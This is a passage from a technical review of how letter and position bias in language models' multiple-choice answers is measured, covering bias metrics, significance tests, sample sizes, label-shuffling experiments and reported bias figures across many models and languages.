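Here $k$ is the number of answer letters, $r_1$ to $r_k$ are their recalls and $\bar r$ is the mean recall. The recalls in the example differ from their mean of 62 by −2, −6, +18 and −10 points. The squares of these differences add up to 464 and average 116, so RStd is the square root of 116, or 10.8 points. Some papers divide RStd by the mean recall and call the result the relative standard deviation, or RSD. In the example, RSD is 0.17.

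*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) uses "RStd" for a different formula, based on how far each letter's share is from $1/k$, so readers need to check which formula a reported RStd comes from. That formula gives 0.31 for the 95 valid choices in the example.

Total variation distance compares the letters' shares of the answer key, $p_i$, with their shares of the model's choices, $q_i$:

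$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

With E included as a fifth letter that is never correct, the differences are 4, 4, 11, 8 and 5 points, and half their sum is 16 points, or 0.16. This is the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to change for its letter totals to match the key. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) uses this measure on test sets with balanced keys.

Choi and colleagues proposed a third measure, Choice Kullback-Leibler Divergence, or CKLD:

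$$\text{CKLD} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows quickly when the model neglects a letter that is often correct. With natural logarithms, the example gives

$$0.25\left(2\ln\frac{0.25}{0.21} + \ln\frac{0.25}{0.36} + \ln\frac{0.25}{0.17}\right) \approx 0.092$$

The invalid answers have a surprisingly large effect on this figure. E has no term because it is never correct, but the five E answers lower the shares of the other letters. If the tester drops those five answers and calculates the shares from the 95 valid ones, CKLD falls to 0.041 and total variation to 0.13, so a paper should state which denominator it used. Choi and colleagues scored only the listed letters, so their results should be compared with the 0.041 figure. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, they measured a CKLD of 0.040 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.494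 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### When the measures mislead

The measures can contradict each other when the answer key is uneven. Choi and colleagues showed this with simulated models that gave the correct answer half the time and otherwise guessed, choosing A at a set rate. Take one of their answer keys, in which A is correct for 55% of questions and B, C and D for 15% each. The formulas give these values for two such models:

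| How the model guesses | RStd | Total variation | CKLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four letters equally | 0 | 0.15 | 0.046 |
| A 55% of the time, the others 15% each | 8.7 points | 0 | 0 |

Choi and colleagues count this against RStd and RSD, since they think a measure of bias should be lowest when the model's choices match the key. For studying letter bias, the opposite conclusion is more convincing. The second model favors A whenever it doesn't know the answer, and total variation and CKLD miss this only because A is correct more often than the other letters in this key. Both also indicate a preference in the first model, which has none. On a balanced key the measures agree, and only the first model scores zero on all three.

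RStd can also miss bias, even on a balanced key, because it uses only the diagonal of the confusion matrix. Suppose the model got 15 of 25 questions right in every row and chose C for all its errors on A, B and D questions. It would choose C 45 times in 100, but RStd would be zero, while total variation would be 0.20.

Wang and colleagues point out that RStd also assumes correct answers are placed at random. If the questions with D as the answer are harder, recall for D will be low even without bias. Zheng and colleagues checked this by shuffling the options in their benchmarks and found no obvious change in the measured bias.

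CKLD becomes infinite if the model never chooses a letter that is sometimes correct. For example, Llama3.1-8B never chose the third label when Bhatt and Ivanova gave it a three-label task of judging how one sentence related to another. Total variation still gave a usable figure, 0.333 on one of the two datasets.

No single measure covers all these cases, so it is most useful to publish the matrix itself and let readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

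### What 100 questions can show

A different sample of 100 questions would have produced somewhat different counts. A confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate. The simplest version assumes that the estimate follows a normal curve, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 questions that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

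$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of questions, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the example, the interval for accuracy is 52% to 71%. Each letter's recall is calculated from only 25 questions, so the intervals are much wider, at 61% to 91% for C and 34% to 70% for D.

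The E answers are the easiest result to interpret, because a single one proves that the model can name an option that isn't there. Only their rate is uncertain, with an interval of 2% to 11%. Finding no invalid answers in 100 would not rule them out, since the Wilson interval would still run up to 3.7%, although the normal method would give an interval of zero width.

RStd is harder to interpret because sampling error can only push it above zero. If the true recall were 62% for every letter, a test with 25 questions per letter would still give an average RStd of about 7.7 points. The observed 10.8 is not far above that. A chi-square test of whether the four recalls differ gives a p-value of 0.18, so a spread at least this large would occur about 18% of the time if the true recalls were equal.

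The column totals give stronger evidence, since they also use the errors. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of mismatch involving C: the 16 questions where the model chose C wrongly and the 5 where it missed a correct C. Without a net preference for or against C, these 21 mismatches should split about evenly. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(16-5)^2}{16+5} = 5.76$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016. With so few mismatches the version of the test makes some difference. An exact calculation gives 0.027, and the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.017. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favours the mid-p and standard versions over the exact one.

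A tester who set out to check the 2022 report about C can use the p-value of 0.016 without adjustment, but one who noticed C only after seeing the table should multiply it by four, because any of the four letters might have stood out. That gives about 0.07. The Stuart–Maxwell test, which extends McNemar's test to all the letters at once, gives 0.06 on the 95 valid answers. *Neurosurgical literature classification* also used Stuart–Maxwell overall and McNemar for each category, to compare automatic classifiers with human labels. Both tests are slightly conservative here because they allow for random variation in the answer key, which the tester has fixed at 25 questions per letter.

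So even an 11-point excess of C is borderline evidence with 100 questions. Strobelt and colleagues also used 100, and a pattern of similar strength in their data would have justified a larger test but little else. A sample of 1,000 questions can give much clearer evidence, even of a smaller preference. In the balanced sample from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo's share of C answers was only 7.3 points above a quarter, but a chi-square test on its letter shares gave a p-value far below 0.0001.

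### How many questions a 3-point excess needs

Suppose the model's true rate of choosing C is 28% when C is correct for 25% of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models, and it works equally well for the difference between a model and the answer key:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

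Here $\delta$ is the excess the test should detect, 0.03 in the example. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real excess of that size. Each question scores +1 if the model chose C wrongly, −1 if it missed a correct C, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the excess, and their variance $v$ is close to the share of questions with either kind of mismatch. In the example that share is 0.21, so the test needs about 1,830 questions.

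| Questions | Smallest excess with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12.8 points |
| 500 | 5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 1,830 | 3.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1.8 points |

A more accurate model makes fewer mismatches, so the test needs fewer questions. With a mismatch rate of 0.10, about 870 would be enough. Testing all four letters requires a stricter threshold, which raises the original figure to about 2,600.

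These numbers hold only if the questions are independent. In RACE, several questions share each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that adjusting for this made the standard error of accuracy on the high-school part of RACE 1.10 times as large. If letter choices clustered to the same degree, the number of questions needed would grow by the square of 1.10, from 1,830 to about 2,200. The effect on letter choices may well be smaller, since the correct letter varies within a passage.

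Near-copies of the same question are a more serious problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied mathematics problems generated from templates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants each of ten templates. The usual correction divides the number of questions by

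$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74, so by this formula the 100 problems from ten templates carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. The same caution applies to a tester who asks 25 questions in four different orders and counts them as 100.

### What a single matrix cannot separate

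The labels stayed in their usual order, so C was always third in the list. A preference for either the letter C or the third position could alone produce the 16 wrong Cs, and even testing thousands of questions in this order would not show which preference the model has.

A third possibility is that the wrong answers listed under C were unusually tempting, perhaps because the question writers tended to put plausible wrong answers in the middle. Shuffling the options before the test removes any such pattern. But shuffling moves only the contents of the options, so each letter stays in the same position.

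The measures calculated from the matrix have the same limitation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises RStd and RSD for ignoring how a model's choices change when the options are reordered. Separating letter bias from position bias requires tests that move the labels and the contents independently. The E column is a partial exception because the list had no fifth place, so a preference for a listed place cannot by itself explain an answer of E.

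## Telling a preference for a letter from a preference for a place

The 2022 explanation is that a surplus of Cs among the training targets made T0-3B favour that letter. If so, the model should favour C wherever it appears in the list. A preference for the third option, whatever its letter, would be harder to attribute to letter counts, though not impossible, because C is normally the third option in lettered training questions too.

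A simple model of the choice shows what the tests have to do. Suppose each option's score has three parts:

$$s = c + \lambda_{\text{label}} + \pi_{\text{place}}$$

Here $c$ measures how well the content answers the question, $\lambda$ is a bonus for the label, and $\pi$ is a bonus for the place. When the labels run from A to D, the third option always gets the combined bonus $\lambda_C + \pi_3$.

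### Four tests

The table shows what each test would find in a model that favours either the letter C or the third place, but not both.

| Test | Preference for the letter C | Preference for the third place | What the test leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the contents under fixed labels | Too many Cs | Too many Cs | Whether the letter or the place is responsible |
| Shuffle the labels | Too many Cs, wherever C stands | Too many third options, whatever their label | Whether the odd label order itself made the bias larger |
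| Remove the labels | No excess | Too many third options | Whether the new way of answering changed the bias |
| Use neutral marks | No excess | Too many third options | Whether the model has a preference among the new marks |

In a rotation, each answer text moves down one place and the last moves to the top, while the letters stay where they are. After four prompts, every text has appeared once under each letter. Like random shuffling of the texts, this rules out tempting wrong answers as the cause of a bias, but C is still always in third place. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four places and found that some models avoided D, but acknowledged that this could not separate the letter from the place. *PageRecall* faced the same problem with its system's excess of Ds. It asked each question again with the answer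 texts reversed and rotated, and took a majority vote. This corrected two of the system's answers on the development questions but did not show what had caused the errors.

Moving the correct answer does help to separate a fixed preference from knowledge. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) points out that if a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy when the correct answer is in a given slot equals the rate at which it picks that slot. The four rates add up to 100%, so the four accuracies must too. A model that always answers C, for example, scores 0%, 0%, 100% and 0%. Ovcharov gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the options from Ukrainian judicial exam questions but hid the questions. Its accuracy was 12.2% with the correct answer at A and 65.0% with it at D, and the four accuracies added up to 143%. The model strongly favoured late slots, but it also recognised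 some correct answers from their wording.

Shuffling the labels means printing them in an order such as B, D, A, C. Combining four rotations of the labels with four rotations of the contents gives 16 prompts, in which each content appears once under every label in every place. The tester then counts the answers by letter and by place. A preference for C appears in the count by letter and averages out of the count by place, and a preference for the third place does the opposite. Of the four tests, only this one can measure both preferences. However, models rarely see lists labelled this way, and if that weakens symbol binding, a letter preference changes more answers than in an ordinary prompt.

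Without labels, the model has to answer in words, so any excess of answers at one position must come from the position itself or from the content of the options that happened to be there. Rotating the options through the positions controls for their content.

A tester can replace the letters with neutral marks, using either the same mark, such as a dash, before every option or different marks with no natural order. Different marks let the model keep answering with a single symbol, but it may favour one of them. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) labelled two choices % and * and found that Llama 3.1 chose % 76.7% of the time. Digits and lower-case letters are poor substitutes because they still form a series, and a model that prefers the first item in a series would still favour 1 or a.

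### The 2023 ablations

Zheng and colleagues used label shuffling and label removal to look for the cause of selection bias. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and 19 open models from the Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, which has five-option common-sense questions. They reported the shuffling results for GPT-3.5-turbo. RStd, the spread of recall between letters or places, is in percentage points.

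| Labels | RStd, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling removes any effect of position from each letter's recall, yet RStd barely changed. Removing the labels eliminated most of the bias. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letter bias was a main cause of selection bias and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

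Label removal had a similar effect in most of the other models. Across all 20, average RStd fell from 12.4 to 6.0 points on MMLU, from 10.9 to 5.8 on ARC-Challenge, and by about half on CommonsenseQA. The remaining RStd varied widely, even within a model family. On MMLU, it fell from 17.4 to 2.6 points for Llama-13B, but only from 8.5 to 7.0 for Llama-30B.

Two Llama 2 models went the other way on two of the three benchmarks:

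| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 7.5 → 9.6 | 6.0 → 11.5 | 10.2 → 5.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.1 → 4.9 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 7.3 → 4.9 |

Zheng and colleagues call these increases slight. That is fair for the 70B model, because ARC-Challenge has about 1,170 test questions, and at this model's accuracy sampling error alone would produce an RStd of about 1.9 points. But the 13B model's RStd on the same benchmark nearly doubled. A few other models also had small increases on one benchmark. For example, Vicuna-v1.5-13B's RStd rose from 2.8 to 5.6 on CommonsenseQA.

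They suggest this happens because letter bias and position bias can cancel out. In the formula above, a model with a bonus of 0.5 for C and a penalty of 0.5 for the third place would look unbiased until someone removed the labels. So a low RStd in an ordinary test does not show that both preferences are weak.

### Random words and the pattern in the examples

These results came from prompts without solved examples. Adding examples can introduce a different preference. Llama-30B avoided C without examples but favoured it when Zheng and colleagues put five before each question.

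Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, show how strong this influence can be. They built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions that each consist of five to twenty random words. The four options are also random words, and one is marked correct at random, so a model should score about 25%. They gave the questions, each preceded by five solved examples, to 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95.4% and Nemotron-Cascade-8B 95.2%. Nemotron-3-Nano averaged 89.1% but exceeded 95% in one arrangement. The lowest average for any model was 40.3%.

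The scores were possible because, in each run, the experimenters put the correct option in the same place in the test question and in all five examples. A prompt might contain five nonsense questions answered "A", followed by a sixth whose correct answer was also "A", so a model could get it right by copying the letter.

A fixed preference for a letter or a place cannot explain these averages. By Ovcharov's sum rule, such a preference would gain as much in one run as it lost in the others, for an average of 25%. The high scores therefore measure how readily a model follows the pattern in the examples, which is separate from a standing letter or position bias. GPT-OSS-20B referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.7% without mentioning them, and Gemma-3-27B followed the pattern less, averaging 44.4%. A test for a standing preference should leave out solved examples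 or balance the answers in them.

Nowak and colleagues report conflicting results for the original order, in which the correct answers are in random places and the examples give no clue to the next answer. They write that all models scored around 25%, but the original-order column in their results table ranges from 34.4% to 99.4%. The averages in that table fit four runs per model instead of the expected five, so the column may hold one of the runs with moved answers.

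### Dashes and full-text answers

To reduce these effects, Nowak and colleagues propose a protocol called Matched-and-Dashed. It puts a dash before every option and tells the model to finish with "the answer is" and the exact words of its choice. A program extracts that text, and a small language model converts the text and each option into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The option closest in meaning to the extracted text counts as the answer, so the match still works if the model changes the wording slightly. The protocol needs no access to token probabilities and took about 3% longer than the standard method in a timing test.

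| Model | NonsenseQA average, letters | NonsenseQA average, dashes and full text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 26.8% |

In a plain-language summary of *ABCD*, Nowak and colleagues write that most of the models that scored 95% on nonsense fell back to roughly 25%. The table does not support this, since both models that averaged above 95% still scored about twice the chance level. The models had no letters left to copy, but the correct option was still in the same position in every example, and the protocol does not hide that. Nowak and colleagues list position bias as something the protocol exposes but does not correct.

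On five real benchmarks, the protocol cut the variance of accuracy between arrangements to about a third of its former level on average. Variance fell most on CommonsenseQA, to 11% of its former level, and hardly at all on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. On most of the benchmarks, the experimenters again moved the answers in the examples together with those in the test questions, so part of the improvement comes from less copying. They left the examples unchanged only on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where variance fell by about half. Average accuracy on GPQA hardly changed, at 37.3% with letters and 36.2% with dashes, but GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy dropped from 45.6% to 36.7%.

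### What else changes without labels

Removing the labels also changes how the model has to answer, so a drop in bias afterward doesn't measure letter bias alone. When Zheng and colleagues removed the labels, GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out its chosen option. For the open models, they compared the probabilities of the options' words, adjusted for length, instead of the probabilities of the letters. Neither method requires the model to match an option to its label, so errors in that step disappear along with any letter bias.

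Scoring the words of each answer also favours common phrases, and this can hide a preference for a place. Without labels, Llama-13B's RStd on MMLU was only 2.6, but its accuracy fell to 29.1%, close to chance. It may have looked unbiased mainly because its scores depended on the phrases themselves and hardly on the list of options.

A better experiment changes the labels and the form of the answer separately. Nowak and colleagues did this on NonsenseQA, marking the options with letters or dashes and asking for the answer as a letter or in full. The form of the answer mattered more than the labels. Asking for the full text brought six of the 13 models close to chance when the options kept their letters, and eight when dashes replaced the letters. Because this experiment involved copying from examples, the proportions may differ for standing preferences.

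*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The experimenters compared three versions, one that kept the letters and scored them, one that kept the letters but scored the words, and one that removed the letters and scored the words. The version without letters did best on all three measures, but the order of the options still affected the answers. They saw the same in Qwen and InternVL models.

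Removing or weakening the labels can strengthen a preference for a place. Brucks and Toubia found that GPT-4 chose the first of two options 53.6% of the time when the labels were letters and 73.4% when they were symbols. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that using labels that are about equally common in English somewhat reduced letter bias but made position bias considerably more frequent. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* similarly found that models writing their own questions put the correct answer first more often when they wrote the options without labels.

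The simple formula therefore fails, because the bonus for a place can depend on the labels. The position bias without labels may be larger than the position bias in the ordinary prompt. This offers a second explanation for the Llama 2 exceptions, in which removing the labels created or enlarged the preference for a place and nothing had to cancel out. Shuffling the labels on those two models would help decide between the explanations.

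### Whether letter or place matters more

Brucks and Toubia came closest to measuring both preferences in one experiment. They showed models a reference set of items, such as five countries, and two other sets, then asked which of the two was closer to the reference set, or farther from it. They drew the sets at random and swapped the labels and the contents independently, so an unbiased model would choose each label and each place half the time. With letters as labels, GPT-4 chose B over C in 74.3% of cases and the first option in 53.6%, so the letter had the larger effect. With symbols, it chose % over * in 54.2% of cases and the first option in 73.4%, so the place had the larger effect. Which preference is larger therefore depends partly on the labels. The letter result may be specific to this task, because the reference set was always called A, and B is next to A in the alphabet.

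Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues. They used reversals in place of rotations and counted how often the model changed its answer:

- Reversing only the labels leaves every content in place. A pure letter bias can change the answer, but a pure position bias cannot.
- Reversing the order of the options, each with its own label, moves every content but keeps its letter. Here only a position bias can change the answer.

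| Answers that changed on MMLU | Labels reversed | Labelled options reversed |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0% | 32.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.2% | 31.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 55.1% | 49.6% |

For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5-turbo, order mattered more than labels in 17 of 18 comparisons across six benchmarks. The three Llama 2 chat models showed no consistent pattern.

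The two studies tested different versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, and their results can both be right because they measure different things. RStd rises when a model repeatedly favours the same letter or place. The rate of changed answers also includes changes in all directions, which may leave every letter and place equally popular. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), correcting for an estimated preference for each letter made the answers less lopsided but barely reduced how often a new order changed them, which supports this distinction. Reversal also swaps B with C, so a model that favoured both equally would show no change. Most of the models that Wei and colleagues tested did favour B or C.

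Results for newer models are just as mixed. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) asked models to pick the better of two responses. A response's place influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro more than its label did, and both models favoured the later response. The label had more influence on GPT-4o. Letter bias therefore dominates in GPT-3.5-turbo and many open models of 2023, when bias is measured as a consistent preference, but this is not a general rule.

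Ovcharov tested the claim on newer models by changing the option labels. With the exam questions still hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time under Latin letters, 9.8% under Cyrillic letters and 9.0% under digits. If the model were avoiding the letter A, it should have chosen the first option more often when the label was 1. The labels did affect how often it chose the last option, which was 41.5% of the time under Latin letters, 47.7% under Cyrillic letters and 31.0% under digits. Ovcharov concluded that the bias was "positional first and token-dependent second". But hiding the questions gave the models little information for choosing an answer. All three sets of labels were also in their usual order, so the test could not distinguish an aversion to the first label in any series from an aversion to the first position. Only shuffling the labels could do that.

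## How large the bias is in different models and conditions

Published measurements of selection bias range from almost zero to the extreme case of a model that gave the same letter on every question. The size of the bias depends on the model, the difficulty of the questions, the prompt and sometimes the language, so a new figure is best compared with one measured under similar conditions.

### Letter shares in earlier models

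In June 2024, Wei and colleagues reported how often six models chose each letter when the options were in their ordinary order. The table shows the share of A answers for four of the models. The Llama models are the chat versions.

| Benchmark | A is correct | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | GPT-3.5-turbo | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 0.05% | 11.4% | 19.0% | 23.5% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 47.8% | 11.3% | 21.3% | 15.3% |
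| ARC-Challenge | 22.6% | 57.4% | 7.2% | 18.5% | 18.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 27.6% | 69.2% | 8.0% | 19.9% | 24.3% |
| MathQA (five options) | 20.8% | 38.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

On MMLU, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, Llama-2-7B chose A at least twice as often as A was correct. But it chose A for about five of the 10,042 questions in HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description. A fixed bonus for the letter A cannot explain both results. If the model learned its preference from letter counts in training, it must have learned different preferences for different kinds of question.

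The bias was most extreme on Winogrande, a fill-in-the-blank test with two options. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B chose B more than 99% of the time, while Llama-2-70B chose A every time. All three scored close to chance.

Models generally changed their answers more often on harder questions, as expected if a small bonus for a letter or position matters most when a model is unsure. When Wei and colleagues reversed the order of the options' contents but kept the letters in place, PaLM 2 changed 7% of its answers on HellaSwag, where its accuracy was 92%. It changed 32% on MMLU, where its accuracy was 63%, and 59% on MathQA, where its accuracy was 31%. MathQA also differs in subject and number of options, but across the 57 subjects of MMLU, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-70B also tended to change more answers in subjects where their accuracy was lower. This trend was weak or absent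 in the two smaller Llama models, which had low accuracy in most subjects.

### Model size, examples and reasoning

Li and colleagues give the widest set of figures for more recent models. They measure the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy on MMLU as the correct option moves through the four positions.

They used four prompts. Two asked for a direct answer, one with no examples and one with five solved examples, and the other two asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, measured with the models' "thinking" modes turned off.

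| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

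The four accuracies are recalls, so RStd is their standard deviation and the gap is their range. The range of four values is always between 2 and about 2.8 times their standard deviation, so the average RStd of 12.4 that Zheng and colleagues found on MMLU in 2023 corresponds to a gap of roughly 25 to 35 points. By comparison, even Qwen3-1.7B had a fairly small bias when it answered directly without examples. The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues ranked letter probabilities for most of their models, while Li and colleagues scored generated answers.

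When models answer directly, the smallest model has the largest gap, but Qwen3-8B has a smaller gap than Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V4, which are many times its size. This only partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are much less biased.

Reasoning had a more consistent effect. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt without examples narrowed the gap in six of the eight models, and the largest gap fell from 15.3 to 5.1 points. The gap stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and widened slightly for DeepSeek-V3.2.

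Thinking modes, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, may reduce the bias further. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less biased in this mode, while DeepSeek-V4 already showed little bias with the ordinary reasoning prompt. Li and colleagues call thinking models "nearly immune to position bias", but they tested only these two, both from the same developer.

The solved examples had no consistent effect. With five examples before a direct question, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven spread of letters in the examples may add to the bias. That would be consistent with the copying Nowak and colleagues observed.

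### Other languages

Li and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning prompts in four more languages, using translated MMLU questions. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
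| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Each translated test had 1,425 questions, so at 80% accuracy, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 2 points. The English test had roughly ten times as many questions, which reduces that gap to about 0.7 points.

The large gaps far exceed sampling error, but they follow no simple pattern. Qwen3-32B was almost even in Chinese and very uneven in Arabic, while GPT-5.2 was uneven mainly in Chinese. Li and colleagues do not explain these differences. They counted an answer as correct only if its letter matched the key, so a formatting problem that affected one letter in one language could also have produced a gap. Either way, a small gap in English does not guarantee a small gap in another language.

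### Why average scores can hide the bias

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models with 0.5 to 22 billion parameters on 500 MMLU questions. Each model answered every question four times, with the option contents rotated under fixed letters. Replies were limited to eight tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

In the original order, three models gave one letter more than half the time:

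| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23% | 6% | 12% | 58% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 7% | 20% | 17% | 56% |

None of the other 21 models gave any letter more than 35% of the time. All three models in the table have fewer than 2 billion parameters, but Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the other 21, is also that small and did not show a strong preference.

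Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy of 35.0% gives no hint of its preference. To see why, suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing letter $L$ for a share $\pi_L$ of its guesses. Its accuracy on questions whose correct letter is $L$ is

$$k + (1-k)\,\pi_L$$

The four values of $\pi_L$ add up to 1, so if each letter is correct equally often, the average accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$, which does not depend on the preference.

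Ali estimated that Llama-3.2-1B chose A for 90% of its guesses. Its overall accuracy was 35%, so the formula gives a $k$ of about 13%. The model should then get about 91% of questions right when the answer is A and about 16% when it is another letter. This agrees with Ali's finding that the model was accurate at A and below chance at B, C and D. Because each letter was correct for between 118 and 129 of the 500 questions, the model's expected score with this preference for A could only range from about 33.9% to 35.6%.

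The cancellation is exact only when the preference affects just the model's guesses. If it also overrides answers the model partly knows, it lowers the average even on a balanced key. Ali's results suggest this may happen, though none of the statistical models fully fitted the data.

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* also found that the bias mostly cancelled out in overall scores. Some models avoided D, but scores with the options in their original order were very close to the average over all four answer positions, because the correct answers were spread roughly evenly among the letters.

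An uneven answer key removes this protection. In the Ukrainian judicial exam questions that Ovcharov used, A was correct 29.0% of the time. With the questions hidden, Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time, which alone would give it a score of 28.7%. Its actual score of 29.2% is therefore little evidence of knowledge.

### Errors that models share

A letter preference can also mislead researchers who study which questions models get wrong together. Models that favour A will tend to succeed together on questions whose answer is A and fail together on the others, and researchers could mistake these shared failures for shared gaps in knowledge.

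Ali looked for such groups by calculating how strongly success on each question correlated with success on every other question across the 24 models. The largest pattern in these correlations reflected overall skill, and the second largest reflected which letter was correct. Models that answered D more often scored lower on this second pattern, with a correlation of −0.90.

Rotating the answers showed that the pattern depended on the correct answer's letter or position, not on the subject of the question. For example, when a question's correct answer moved from B to C, behaviour on that question came to resemble earlier behaviour on questions whose answer was C. Behaviour after rotation had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.64 with the pattern for the new letter, but only −0.06 to 0.16 with earlier behaviour on the same question. Because each letter kept its position, rotation could not separate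 a preference for a letter from a preference for a position.

This does not show that the 24 models share a favourite letter. Most of the apparent gap in the group's knowledge came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose answers were very lopsided. When Ali removed it, the second pattern shrank to a size that differences in skill and guessing could explain, although a weaker letter effect remained. Removing any other single model hardly changed the pattern.

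Ali also tested how letter shares measured from randomly sampled answers depend on the seed, a starting number that software can use to generate random choices. When every question in a run used the same seed, a random draw that favoured B on one question favoured it on the others too. Qwen2.5-7B's letter shares then varied between runs almost 12 times as much as chance would predict. With a separate seed for each question, the variation was normal. A preference that appears in only one shared-seed run may therefore come from the seed.

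### Strong models on easy and hard questions

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 five-option questions from the American law school entrance exam, first with the options in their original order and then with them shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the original order and 98.7% with the shuffled one. Across the six stronger models, between 0.5% and 6.2% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

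For two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the figure was 25% to 30%, but gains and losses nearly balanced. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 150 questions and gained 158. Ku attributes these changes to randomness, which is plausible because, with the options in the same order, that model gave the same answer five times in a row on only 35% of questions.

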